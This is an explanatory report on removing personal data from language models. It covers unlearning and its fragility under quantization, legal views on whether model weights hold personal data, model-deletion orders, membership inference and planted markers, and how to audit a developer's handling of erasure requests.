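A developer could unlearn data after every request with little compute, but Grasshoff and colleagues warn that a model may deteriorate sharply as deletions accumulate, and that the damage may affect some groups more than others. Anyone who can compare the model before and after a deletion may also learn something about the deleted data. Unlearning also provides weaker evidence than retraining that the deletion succeeded. Thudi and colleagues showed that different datasets can produce the same weights, so an auditor has to examine the unlearning procedure as well as its result.

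### Whether the information is really gone

Much of the recent evidence on this comes from *quantization*, a common way to make a finished model smaller and cheaper to run. Developers often store weights with 16 bits each and round them to four bits for use, which leaves only 16 possible values within each group of weights. Suppose the available values are 0.1 apart and unlearning changes a weight from 0.32 to 0.33. Both round to 0.3, so the change disappears. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) gives the general condition that a change disappears when the old and new weights round to the same value. *QUAIL* (2026) states that any change smaller than the rounding step disappears, which is slightly too strong, because a change from 0.349 to 0.351 moves the rounded value from 0.3 to 0.4.

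In a large model, unlearning moves few weights across a rounding boundary. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) estimates that unlearning changes each of the 8 billion weights in Llama-3.1-8B by about 0.000001, while the rounding step is about 0.00084. If the weights are spread evenly between boundaries, about one in 840 will round differently.

Rounding a model's weights to four bits can restore information that unlearning had suppressed. *Forgetting That Sticks* cites a 2025 experiment in which it restored up to 83% of the forgotten information. *DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) tested seven unlearning methods on another Llama model with 8 billion weights, using the benchmarks TOFU (questions about invented authors), MUSE-News (news articles) and WikiBio-WPU (biographies). Four-bit rounding systematically restored forgotten content, even in models that had passed the same checks at 16 bits.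 No method combined strong forgetting, good general performance and resistance to rounding.

Some methods appear to resist rounding because they hardly change the model. *Forgetting That Sticks* covers 94 experiments with existing methods. Those that survived rounding had reduced accuracy on the unwanted material by only 1.6 percentage points on average, which is within the measurement error of the paper's multiple-choice test. With gradient-based methods, the unwanted knowledge returned every time.

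The rounding software receives only the altered weights, so any content that reappears must still have been in them. The methods that failed had therefore hidden the information rather than removed it.

Newer methods do better. Khan and Sohel simulated the rounding during unlearning, and their model stayed below the chosen limit for recovered content in three out of three runs, while an established method, SalUn, did so in one. *Forgetting That Sticks* proposes making every change larger than the rounding step. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) tests a method called MASC on the MUSE benchmark, which measures how much of a text the model can repeat word for word and how many factual questions about it the model can answer. Lower scores mean less remains:

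| Material | Measure | Before rounding | After 4-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | Repeated text | 1.10 | 5.79 |
| News | Factual questions | 19.37 | 28.80 |
| Books | Repeated text | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Books | Factual questions | 30.90 | 25.48 |

The results for books held up well. For news, the model still repeated little text, but its score on factual questions rose by almost half. Even a model that had never seen the articles could answer some of those questions from other sources, so the target score should be above zero.

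A method that still works after rounding may fail in other ways. Xue and colleagues cite work in which a model passed one test of unlearning but failed another. For now, a company that adjusts Model A's weights should tell Marta that it has tried to reduce the post's influence, not that the post no longer affects the model.

### Filtering the output

A filter checks the model's answers and blocks or changes some of them before the user sees them. It costs little and works immediately, but it leaves the weights unchanged, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model without the filter. The CNIL therefore treats filters as a fallback for when retraining would be disproportionate, either temporarily or permanently, and requires the developer to show that they are effective and hard to circumvent. In its 2024 draft, the CNIL offered no such fallback and told developers to consider retraining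 whenever the burden was not disproportionate.

The simplest filter for Marta would block her name, but it would also block the swimmer and the doctoral student who share it, and credits for the novels she translated. It would miss an answer about "a Lisbon translator" and her quarrel with a client. If a chatbot refuses to discuss her, users may also guess that she objected. The CNIL prefers general rules that detect personal details in answers and replace them where the service doesn't need to provide them. If a developer keeps a list of names, it has to protect the list.

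Before choosing any of these remedies, the company should find out where an unwanted answer came from. Many chatbots search the web or a database and pass the results to the model. If the post came from such a database, the company can delete it there, and retraining the model would not help.

### Whether a model contains personal data

The company's obligations for Model A depend partly on whether the model itself contains personal data. If it does, Marta's rights can apply to the weights as well as to the corpus and the chatbot's answers.

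Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) argued in a discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024), that language models do not store personal data. In the paper's example, software splits the name "Mia Müller" into fragments such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller" and turns them into numbers. Training then adjusts the model's weights so that "ller" becomes a likely continuation of "Mü" in certain contexts. The full name is not stored anywhere, and the commissioner regards the relationships between fragments as patterns of language, not information about Mia. The EU's Court of Justice has treated IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers as personal data where they could lead to a particular person, but according to the commissioner, the fragments have no such direct link.

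Researchers have extracted training text from models, but the paper argues that this usually takes expertise, time and access to the original data, because without that data nobody can tell a memorised fact from an invented one. EU law disregards ways of identifying someone that are illegal or take disproportionate effort. Denmark's data protection authority had reached a similar conclusion in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report that contains only aggregated results.

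On this view, Marta could still request access, correction or erasure for the chatbot's input and output, but not for its weights. A company could also lawfully use a model that another developer had trained unlawfully.

The EDPB rejected such a general exemption that December. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) requires regulators to assess models individually. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant risk that someone could extract their data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, whether deliberately or by accident. Regulators must consider all the means the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data, so a published model may need stronger evidence than one that only employees can access. A developer that cannot document its claim of anonymity may be in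 breach of the accountability principle.

The EDPB has the better argument about fragments. An ordinary database also stores Mia's name as a series of numbers, which software turns back into letters. Models have also been compared to encrypted data, and the commissioner replies that no key can restore the whole training corpus from a model. This is true, but a model can still contain some passages from the corpus. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that memorisation increases with a model's capacity and that researchers have changed specific facts in models. The commissioner's argument about effort is stronger for obscure people like Marta than for public figures, because a chatbot may correctly answer a simple question about a public figure.

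The Swiss law firm Vischer takes a position between the two. It treats the user's prompt as the key to the information and asks, for each application, whether anyone is reasonably likely to enter a prompt that identifies a person. Under this test, the same model could contain personal data in one service but not in another.

It is also easier to meet the EDPB's test than to show that the data no longer affects the model. Marta's post may have slightly changed millions of weights without leaving anything that anyone could extract. If the same is true for everyone else in the corpus, Model A would be anonymous and her right to erasure would not apply to it, even though her post affected it.

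Later guidance has followed the EDPB. In January 2026 the CNIL wrote that large language models trained on public sources generally contain personal data, especially about public figures. But the CNIL also lets a developer show that it cannot identify a particular person within its model, in which case Marta might have to supply prompts that reveal her data. Grasshoff and colleagues warn that reading this exception broadly would let developers avoid complying with most requests.

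Courts have disagreed on a similar question in copyright law. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained reproductions of song lyrics they had memorised. The same month, the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, did not store copies of the pictures used to train it. Neither court applied the GDPR's definition of personal data, so the rulings do not settle Marta's case.

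In August 2024, Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* suggested that Hamburg's position could divide Europe and the United States. A month later, California adopted Assembly Bill 1008, which supports the opposite view. Since 1 January 2025, the CCPA has stated that personal information can exist in abstract digital formats, including AI systems capable of outputting it. Like the EDPB's test, this definition depends on whether someone can get personal information out of the system rather than on how the weights represent it.

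If a model could output the profile of Daniel that its developer bought from a broker, he could therefore argue that his expanded deletion right, which begins in 2027, covers the model as well as the purchased file. But Assembly Bill 1008 does not say how to delete information from weights, and publicly available information is still exempt.

### Orders to delete whole models

US regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete an entire model. The best-known case involved Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the company had misled users about facial recognition and kept their photos after they deactivated their accounts. A settlement announced in January 2021 required Everalbum to delete the data and, within 90 days, any models or algorithms it had developed "in whole or in part" from it, according to Mintz (2024).

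According to Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*, the reasoning is that a company that deletes the photos but keeps the facial recognition software still benefits from data it should not have had. In a statement quoted by Gesser, Rubin and Gressel, one FTC commissioner called the order an important change of course, because earlier settlements had let companies keep such technology. In 2019, the FTC had already ordered Cambridge Analytica to destroy algorithms derived from Facebook users' data.

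Deleting a model avoids having to remove one person's influence from its weights. An auditor still has to look for checkpoints, backups and derived models, as with any other deletion. The phrase "in whole or in part" also covers a model that the company fine-tuned from the original.

*Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* describes how other regulators and litigants have since sought the same remedy, and how its scope has grown beyond unlawfully collected data. Law360 reported in 2026 that the FTC itself could be moving away from deletion remedies, which had been common under its previous chair, Lina Khan. Its settlement with OkCupid and Match Group, which it had accused of deceiving users by sharing their data with a third party, required no deletion. But in June 2026 the FTC ordered an education technology company to delete unnecessary data after a breach affecting 10.1 million students, according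 to Mealey's *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (2026). Neither case is evidence that the FTC still orders companies to delete models.

European regulators can also order the deletion of a model. The European Data Protection Board says such an order must be proportionate, and that regulators may consider whether retraining would solve the problem. An order to delete a model over a single post in its training data would be hard to justify, but the case would be much stronger if its developer had trained it on millions of private messages.

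### Treating the old model like a backup

The company's remaining option is to delete the post from its corpora and leave Model A in service until Model B is ready. The EDPB already accepts a similar delay for backups, and the CNIL's advice on models similarly allows periodic retraining, with filters in the meantime.

Model A differs from a backup in three ways that limit the comparison. It answers questions every day, whereas a backup sits unused until something goes wrong. A company may also keep a popular model for years, while a well-managed backup expires on a fixed date. Finally, software can repeat the deletions at the single point when a backup is restored, but engineers can fine-tune Model A or use its output as training data at any time.

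The delay is easier to defend if the company sets dates in advance and records what it does:

| Date | Action | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March | Delete the post from stored corpora and filter Model A's output | Deletion log and filter tests |
| 1 June | Start training Model B from new random weights, without the post | Corpus manifest and training records |
| 31 October | Withdraw Model A and delete its weights, checkpoints and derived models | Deletion log and server records |

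If the company started Model B from Model A's weights, the post's influence could carry over, as with the sites that opted out between the two versions of Apertus. Approximate unlearning might reduce that influence in the meantime, but the company would still have to take Model A out of service by the set date.

Marta's extended deadline of 3 June falls before Model B is ready. By that date the company should have told her that it has deleted the post from its corpora, that Model A still reflects training on it, and when it will withdraw that model. The CNIL recommends telling people when a change to the training data has not yet reached the model. If her post had revealed a medical diagnosis and Model A kept repeating it, waiting until October would be much harder to justify.

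The company could have received fewer late requests by leaving some time between assembling the January corpus and training on it. The EDPB lists such a pause as a possible safeguard. The pause matters most for developers that plan to publish their weights, because they cannot set an expiry date for copies on other people's computers.

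## Testing a finished model for data it should not have used

While Model A stays in service, Marta may want to check for herself whether it learned from her post. She cannot see the corpus, the training records or the weights, but she can question the chatbot. Asking it whether it was trained on her post is pointless, because the model has no list of its training documents and may give a confident answer either way.

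She could instead type the first few words of the post and see whether the model continues it. A long exact match would be strong evidence that a copy was in the training data, unless the chatbot had found the post through a web search. A failed attempt would be very weak evidence that no copy was there. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) used a statistical test to pick the 1,000 documents that a small model had most probably trained on. The test was right about 713 of them, but even the easiest of those to extract would have taken over 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance that the model would reproduce it.

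### Membership inference

The test that Hayes and colleagues used is a form of *membership inference*, which uses a model's behaviour to guess whether a given document was in its training data. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) traces the idea to Shokri and colleagues. Researchers call these tests "attacks" because they can also violate privacy. For example, if a model was trained on cancer patients' records, anyone who learns that a man's record was among them learns his diagnosis.

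The simplest version of the test treats an unusually low loss on a document as a sign that the model was trained on it. To calculate the loss, the tester needs the probability the model gives to each token. Anyone can obtain them from a model with published weights, and some paid services return them, but many chatbots return only text.

The tester chooses a cutoff and flags every document that scores beyond it. Two rates describe the result:

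- The *true-positive rate* is the share of training documents that the test flags.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of other documents that it flags by mistake.

If a test flags 30 of 100 training documents and 5 of 100 others, its true-positive rate is 30% and its false-positive rate is 5%. Loosening the cutoff for flagging a document raises both rates. To compare tests without choosing a cutoff, researchers use the *AUC*, the probability that a random training document scores higher than a random document from outside the training data. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

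Loss alone is a poor guide because a model can easily predict some texts it has never seen, such as a standard legal disclaimer. One correction, called zlib after a compression program, compares the loss with how far the program can shrink the text. Stronger tests use *reference models*. The tester trains other models, some with the document and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles. Training even one reference model can cost as much as training the target model.

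### Why earlier results looked better

Several studies reported that membership tests reached an AUC of around 0.8 on large language models without reference models. According to Hayes and colleagues, these studies generally used dates to decide which documents were in the training data. A test set called WikiMIA, for instance, compares Wikipedia text from before 2017 with text from after 2023. A program can separate the two by looking for recent names and events, without using the model. On several published test sets, such programs did better than the membership tests.

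Shi, Xiang and colleagues removed this shortcut in *OLMo-Detect* (2026). They matched documents used to train OLMo 2, a family of language models whose training data is public, to documents outside that data with similar vocabulary and, where possible, similar date and quality. A program given only the words then scored an average AUC of 0.50, no better than guessing. The best of 18 membership tests reached 0.68. When they deliberately mismatched the two groups, the AUC of some tests changed by as much as 0.42, so the choice of comparison documents can affect a test's result more than whether the model trained on the text.

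### How well the strongest tests work

Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models, far more than any auditor could train for a commercial chatbot. Under ordinary training conditions, the AUC still stayed below 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million weights and 0.553 for one with about a billion. Training on the same data repeatedly made documents easier to detect. Over ten passes, the AUC for a model with 140 million weights rose from 0.573 to 0.797.

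All these models are small by current standards. Shi and colleagues found that detection improved as models grew from 1 billion to 13 billion weights but no further at 32 billion, so there is little reason to expect size alone to make the tests reliable.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, came closest to the ideal comparison between a model trained with a document and one trained without it. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly chose one document from each pair. They then repeated a late stage of OLMo 2's training, on 50 billion tokens, and replaced a small part of the original data with the chosen documents. Except for those replacements, the published model had gone through this stage with the same data in the same order.

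The main results cover 4,832 pairs in which the chosen document was new to the model and appeared once. The new model predicted the chosen document better, relative to the published model, in 85.4% of pairs. Training on a document therefore has a measurable effect, but one too small to identify most single documents. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the main test identified 3.8% of the training documents, and an improved version identified 8.8%. No test without a reference model identified more than 1.6%.

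Detection rates varied widely by type of document. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate cutoff for each source, the main test detected 52% of short posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange but only 5.5% of scientific papers. Repeated papers were easier to detect. The rate rose from 6% with one copy to 14% with two, 41% with four and 79% with eight, although each rate is based on only about 100 pairs. The former client's story, which survived in six versions in the AI developer's corpus, might therefore be easier to detect than a post that appeared once.

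Later training weakens the trace. Documents from the first sixth of the stage kept at most 21% of their initial effect by the end, but fine-tuning the model for conversation left 89% of the average effect. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) reports that tests work markedly better on data used for fine-tuning than on data from the main training run. A company that fine-tunes a chatbot on its users' conversations would therefore be easier to test than one that includes them in a huge web corpus.

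### False alarms among a million documents

Even a false-positive rate of 1% produces many false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose a developer is asked to remove a million documents and keeps 1,000 of them by mistake. An auditor tests all million documents with a method that catches 10% of training documents at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| | Wrongly kept | Properly removed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
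| Flagged | 100 | 9,990 | 10,090 |
| Not flagged | 900 | 989,010 | 989,910 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The test misses 900 of the 1,000 violations. Only 100 of the 10,090 documents it flags, or about 1%, are real violations, so an auditor who accused the developer over any one flagged document would be wrong about 99 times in 100.

A stricter cutoff doesn't necessarily help. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the main test in Banaei and colleagues' experiment caught 0.19% of training documents. In this example, it would flag about two wrongly kept documents and 999 others. The improved version caught 2.94%, so about 29 of the 1,028 documents it flagged would be wrongly kept ones.

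An auditor with access to the corpus manifest could still save some work by looking up the 10,090 listed documents first, because about one in 100 of them is a violation, compared with one in 1,000 overall. Marta has no access to the manifest, so she could only suspect a violation.

### Testing a whole collection

Weak evidence about single documents adds up if the question is whether a developer trained on a whole collection, such as a publisher's archive or all the posts on a forum. Banaei and colleagues calculated how many matched pairs a tester would need for an 80% chance of detecting use, with a 5% risk of a false alarm:

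| Reference model | AUC for one document | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Published version from before the final stage of training | 0.603 | 87 |
| Separate run on the same data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
| Identical run without the documents | 0.767 | 13 |

Only a researcher who controls the training could have the identical run. Testers can't do a separate run for most commercial models either, because the training data is secret. They may be able to use an earlier version of the model if the developer has published one.

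The comparison documents must also closely resemble the documents being tested. In the same experiment, training on some scientific papers made the new model better at predicting others it had not seen. This effect was almost twice as large as the effect of training on a particular paper. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unseen papers with unseen Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. Adding more papers would not correct this error.

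The translators' forum would therefore need comparable posts that no developer could have obtained. Writers often leave a draft unpublished because it is worse or unfinished, so a test that used unpublished drafts for comparison could detect the difference in quality instead of the use of the data.

### Planted markers

A site owner can avoid the search for matching documents by creating them. The owner adds a random marker to the text before anyone collects it and later checks whether a model recognises that marker better than similar ones that were never published. There are several kinds:

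- A *canary* is a string that nobody would write by chance, such as "the locker code is 7302 9146".
- A *copyright trap* is an invented passage that an author or publisher hides in a work, often several times.
- A *data watermark* is a random pattern spread across many documents, such as the same odd phrase on every page of a site.

The translators' forum could use a marker as follows:

1. Its software generates 1,000 markers by the same random method.
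2. The software chooses one at random. The forum publishes that marker on its pages and keeps the other 999 secret as controls.
3. After a developer releases a model, the forum measures the model's loss on all 1,000 markers and ranks them from lowest to highest.

If the model was never trained on the published marker, the marker has the same chance of ranking first as each control, which is one in 1,000. A forum that treats first place as evidence of use will therefore accuse an innocent developer in one of every 1,000 tests on average, or one in 100 with 99 controls. These error rates hold for any model, and the forum doesn't need to know how the developer trained it.

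The forum has to choose its markers and test in advance. If it could try many markers and scoring methods and report only the best result, the chance of a false alarm would be higher than one in 1,000. It can publish a commitment to the list of markers and the planned test before the marker goes online, as a developer can for a corpus. It should also count every model it tests, because with 20 unrelated models that weren't trained on its data, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 2%.

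A marker can also help date the copying. The forum barred AI crawlers in its robots.txt file on 9 March. If it changed its marker that day and a later model tested positive for the new one, the developer must have used text published after the opt-out. But the developer might not have crawled the forum, because another site could have copied the marked pages.

The test has a low risk of false alarms, but it can still miss text that was used. A short string that appears only once will probably leave too faint a trace to detect. Repeating the string makes it easier to recognise, but ordinary deduplication may remove the repeated passages before training. Markers also don't work for text that a developer has already collected, so Marta cannot add one to her old post now and use it to test Model A.

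Most site owners also can't get token probabilities, because chatbots do not return them. The forum could give a chatbot the first half of each marker and count correct completions, but this only works if the model has memorised the marker quite well. Xue and colleagues describe another approach, WaterDrum, which slightly alters the wording of the training text according to a secret key. A model trained on enough of this text produces a similar pattern in its own answers, and the owner of the key can look for it in ordinary output.

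### A marker-based test of deletion

Sommer, Song and colleagues (*Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning*, 2020) used markers to test whether a provider had removed a user's data from a model. One of their models sorted news articles into four categories. Before handing over their data, some users took half of their articles, replaced four of the last 15 words in each with four words of their own, and labelled these articles with one randomly chosen category. The model learned to assign that category to almost any article containing the user's four words.

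After asking for deletion, the user sends the model new articles that contain the marker and counts how often it returns the chosen category. Sommer and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis test whose starting assumption, or null hypothesis, is that the provider deleted the data. The user rejects that assumption only if the count is too high to be a plausible coincidence.

| | Provider deleted the data | Provider kept the data |
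|---|---|---|
| Average share of answers with the chosen category | 26.49% | 95.64% |
| User concludes that the provider kept it | False accusation | Correct |
| User concludes that the provider deleted it | Correct | Missed violation |

The share is about a quarter after deletion because there are four categories and the model picks the chosen one by chance. If *q* is this share, the probability that at least *t* of *n* answers show the chosen category after an honest deletion is:

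```
sum from k = t to n of:  C(n, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(n − k)
```

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers out of *n*. Sommer and colleagues used 30 queries and allowed a false-accusation risk of at most 0.1%. This limit sets the cutoff at 17 answers, which an honest provider would reach about once in 2,200 tests. The calculated risk that a model still containing the data would score below 17 and go undetected is less than one in 100 billion.

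The other four datasets contained images, and 30 queries were also enough to keep both error rates below 0.1% for them. In these experiments, 5% of users planted markers.

Those tiny error rates apply to a user whose marker works as well as the average one. Some markers work less well, and others resemble another user's marker, so the model still responds to them after the provider has deleted the data. When Sommer and colleagues accounted for these differences, a single user of the news model had an 8.1% chance of wrongly clearing a provider that had kept the data. The chance fell to 1.3% if two users combined their results and to 0.04% with three.

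Each user needs at least a few dozen examples and must add false labels to some of them before training. The test covers only the model the provider lets users query, so it cannot detect a stored copy of the data. It is also designed for models that choose from fixed categories, whereas a chatbot writes free text.

The disappearance of a marker is weak evidence that the provider removed the rest of a user's data, because a model can stop responding to the marker and still classify the data around it correctly. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *TAPE*, used approximate unlearning on a model that recognises handwritten digits. The model stopped responding to the marker but still classified about 80% of the user's genuine images correctly. This does not prove that those images still influenced the model, because it scored about the same on digits it had never seen.

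### Tests of behaviour and tests of parameters

Xue and colleagues divide methods for checking unlearning into *behavioural* tests, which examine how a model responds to inputs, and *parametric* tests, which examine its weights and how training produced them.

| Method | Kind | What the auditor checks | Access usually needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted markers | Behavioural | Whether the model still responds to the marker | Queries |
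| Membership inference | Behavioural | Whether deleted documents still look like training data | Queries, often with probabilities |
| Certified forgetting | Parametric | Whether a mathematical limit applies to the difference from a retrained model | Weights and details of the training method |
| Repeating the training steps | Parametric | Whether the logged steps produce the weights without the deleted data | Weights, data and logs |

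Xue and colleagues conclude that behavioural tests need less computing and are easier to use on a commercial service, but offer no formal guarantee that the model has forgotten the data. Sommer and colleagues' test has a known error rate, but it measures the model's response to a marker used as a substitute for the data. Parametric tests can give stronger guarantees, but they need much more computing and the provider's cooperation. Many of the mathematical guarantees also rest on assumptions that do not hold for large neural networks.

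TAPE is a behavioural test that needs no marker. The user sends the same inputs to the model before and after unlearning and records how the output probabilities change. A second model then tries to reconstruct the deleted examples from these changes. A closer reconstruction suggests that the provider removed more information about the examples. Wang and colleagues report that TAPE is 4.5 to 75 times faster than marker-based methods, because the user does not have to take part in the original training. But the user has to query the old model before the provider replaces it, and the experiments used classifiers far simpler than a chatbot.

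*TruVRF* (Zhou, Fu and Dai, 2024) measures how much a model's weights change after brief training on the deleted data. The weights should change little if the model retains information from the data, and more if it does not. The method checks which category of data the provider removed, how many examples it removed, and whether they were the right ones. In tests on image classifiers, its average accuracy was above 90% for the categories and the particular examples, and its estimates of the number removed were off by 4.8% to 8.2%. Xue and colleagues class the method as behavioural, but it requires copies of the model from before and after unlearning. A company that sells training data could demand these copies in its contract, but Marta could not.

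A dishonest provider can sometimes pass tests of this kind without having removed the data.

### What a positive or negative result shows

A positive result can be good evidence that a developer used certain data, but a negative result is rarely good evidence that it did not. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that the company trained Model B on Marta's post. The table shows how a test result should change that estimate, assuming a 50% detection rate for the marker. A real marker's detection rate might be higher or much lower.

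| Test | Detects use | False-alarm rate | Estimate after a positive result | Estimate after a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | 10% of the time | 1% | 53% | 9.2% |
| Marker with 999 controls | 50% of the time | 0.1% | 98% | 5.3% |

A negative membership test tells the auditor little, because the test would usually be negative even if the company had used the post. Both positive and negative results from the marker are more informative, but a negative result still leaves about a one-in-19 chance that the company used the data. The company would need records or proofs from the training run to support a claim that it kept the post out of training.

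Even a convincing positive result does not prove that the company broke a promise. Model A would correctly test positive for Marta's post, because the company trained it in January, before she objected. A positive result for Model B would contradict the claim that the company kept the post out of training, though the cause might be an overlooked copy on another site. Neither result would show whether the company still stores the post.

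Website opt-outs are much easier to test, because an investigator can load the same page with and without Global Privacy Control as often as necessary. The same test on a language model would require two versions whose training data differ only in the documents in question, which Banaei and colleagues had for one training stage of a small model. A forum that plants a marker may have to wait months for a developer to train and release a new model, and then gets one result per training run. When a website loads a tracker despite the signal, the investigator can also record the violation directly rather than infer it from probabilities.

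## Running an audit of an AI developer

By November, Model B is in service and Marta has complained to a data protection authority, which sends an auditor to the professional network. The auditor could look at request logs, deletion logs, corpus manifests, training records and the model itself. These differ greatly in cost and in how much they can prove, so the order matters:

1. Fix the scope and define a failure.
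2. Copy the request log, the manifests and the list of training runs.
3. Submit test requests.
4. Draw a random sample of real requests.
5. Trace each one from the log to the corpus and the training run.
6. Compare the volume of data and computing with the declared corpus.
7. Test the model.

### Scope and records

The audit's scope should specify the models, the corpus versions, the period in which requests arrived and the claims to be checked. For Model B, the audit might cover the 12,000 erasure requests and objections that the company logged between 1 January and 15 May, when it froze the June corpus. Requests that arrived after that date could not have affected the corpus and belong in the next audit.

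Before seeing any results, the auditor also has to decide what counts as a failure. If Marta's post is in the June corpus word for word, the company has clearly failed. A newsletter that quotes 40 words of it is a harder case. Deciding that case after the results are in would let either side choose the answer that suits it. A lawful refusal is not a failure, but the auditor should check that the exception applied.

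The auditor copies the records before telling the company which requests the questions will cover, because an employee could otherwise quietly correct the relevant entries. If the company published a commitment to its corpus before training, the auditor can check that the manifest still matches that commitment. The list of training runs should include abandoned runs and fine-tuning, because a list of released models would omit a run that only supplied another model's starting weights.

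### Test requests

An auditor cannot find missing requests by reading the log. The auditor therefore opens ordinary-looking accounts, posts some text, submits requests through every channel the company offers, including email and letter, and checks whether each request appears in the log. The auditor should open the accounts at different times and from different network addresses, or employees may recognise them and handle their requests with unusual care.

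Some of these tests need months of preparation. To test whether the company excludes text from training, the auditor has to post the text and object to its use in training before the company freezes a corpus. An auditor who first arrives in November can immediately test how the company records requests and deletes posts, but will have to wait for Model C to test exclusion from training.

An auditor can also check the developer's log against outside lists of requests. AI developers have no counterpart to California's central record of DROP requests, but the data protection authority could supply the names of people who complained and can prove that they sent a request. If it names 50 people and the log contains requests from 46 of them, 8% of this group's requests are missing. The share for all requests is probably lower, because people whose requests get lost have more reason to complain.

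### Sampling real requests

Checking 12,000 requests by hand would take years, so the auditor picks some at random. Suppose 1% of all requests failed. Each random request then has a 99% chance of being fine, and the chance that 299 of them are all fine is:

```
0.99^299 = 0.0495
```

A company with a failure rate of 1% would therefore pass a check of 299 requests without a single failure less than 5% of the time. If the auditor finds no failures in 299, a rate of 1% or more can be ruled out at 95% confidence. Stricter limits need larger samples:

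| Failure rate to rule out | Requests to check, if none fails |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The total number of requests hardly affects these figures, so a sample of 299 is enough for 12,000 requests or 12 million. If a small developer has only 80 requests, the auditor should check all of them. The same table applies to test requests. If 59 test requests all appear in the log, the auditor can rule out that the company loses 5% or more of similar requests.

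A clean sample is still compatible with a good many failures. Just under 1% of 12,000 is almost 120 people.

If the auditor finds 3 failures in 300 requests, the best estimate of the failure rate is 1%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.9%. A sample of 300 would contain three or more failures only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were at the lower limit, and three or fewer only 2.5% of the time if it were at the upper limit. For 12,000 requests, that range is roughly 25 to 350 failures.

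The auditor will be unable to decide some cases, perhaps because the company has already deleted the text and kept no fingerprint. Leaving these cases out would reward the company for keeping poor records. If there are eight of them besides the three failures, the auditor can report a second failure rate that counts all 11 as failures, which gives a range of about 1.8% to 6.5%.

A random sample can also miss a problem that affects only a small group. Suppose 60 of the 12,000 requests came by post and the company mishandled every one. A sample of 299 would contain one or two of them on average, with a 22% chance of containing none. The auditor should therefore sample each channel and type of request separately, or check every request in small groups.

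### From the log to the training run

For each sampled request, the auditor follows the data as far as the trail goes. In Marta's case:

| Stage | What the auditor asks | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Request log | Does the entry date from 3 March and cover both the erasure and the objection? | The log and Marta's own copy of her request |
| Storage | Is the post gone from every place that held it? | The deletion log, then a search of the live database and the exports |
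| Corpus | Is the post or a copy in the June corpus? | The manifest, then a search of the text for near-duplicates and her name |
| Training run | Did the training program read that corpus and nothing else? | The storage access log and the settings of the run |

The auditor should count every failure and find its cause, because three failures in 300 could be isolated mistakes or signs of thousands more. If an employee misread one letter, the failure may affect one person. If the export program ignored objections made through the mobile app, the failure affects everyone who objected that way, and the auditor can list them all with a database query.

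If the company's own data still has account numbers, a program can check every objection against the export. Auditors need to sample only when someone has to read search results and decide whether a "Marta Silva" is the right person.

The auditor should also trace some data from the corpus back to its source, as financial auditors do with invoices. The auditor picks documents from the corpus and asks where each came from and what terms applied on the day it was collected. This can uncover a dataset with no recorded source, or a site whose robots.txt file the crawler never read. It is a poor way to find individual violations, because if one document in a million should have been removed, a sample of a few thousand will almost certainly miss them all.

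### Data the company did not declare

All these checks compare requests with a corpus that the company itself has declared. To look for undeclared data, the auditor can start with the invoices. A payment to a data vendor for files missing from the manifest needs an explanation. The auditor can then compare the number of tokens in the manifest with the number that the training program counted. These should match exactly, after allowing for text that the company deliberately used more than once.

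Computing time provides a rougher check that is harder to falsify, because a cloud provider or the finance department may have its own records of it. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of calculations in a training run as:

```
6 × weights × tokens
```

If Model B has 8 billion weights and trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training required 7.2 × 10^23 calculations. At 400 trillion calculations a second per processor, that would take 500,000 processor-hours, spread over thousands of processors. If the developer was billed for 600,000, the extra 100,000 would be enough to train on another 3 trillion tokens. Crashes, restarts and experiments could also account for the extra hours, so the auditor should ask for the record of each job.

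The comparison would miss smaller additions because they fall within its margin of error. Training on an undeclared export of members' posts with 20 billion tokens would take about 670 processor-hours, or 0.13% of the run. Marta's post, at 550 tokens, would take one processor less than a tenth of a second. The comparison can therefore expose a large hidden corpus or a hidden training run, but to check for a single post the auditor has to rely on the access logs, or on a proof or hardware report that covers the whole run.

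### Testing the model last

The auditor runs statistical tests on the model last, because they produce too many false alarms without particular documents to check. By then the records should have narrowed the search, for instance to 200 posts in an export that nobody can explain. The auditor can test these posts as a group against similar posts the model was not trained on, or test the model for markers planted in test accounts before the company froze the corpus.

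After a positive result, the auditor should go back to the records to find out how the text got into the corpus. If the records show that the text is in the corpus, the auditor should keep that finding even when the result is negative.

### What data protection authorities can demand

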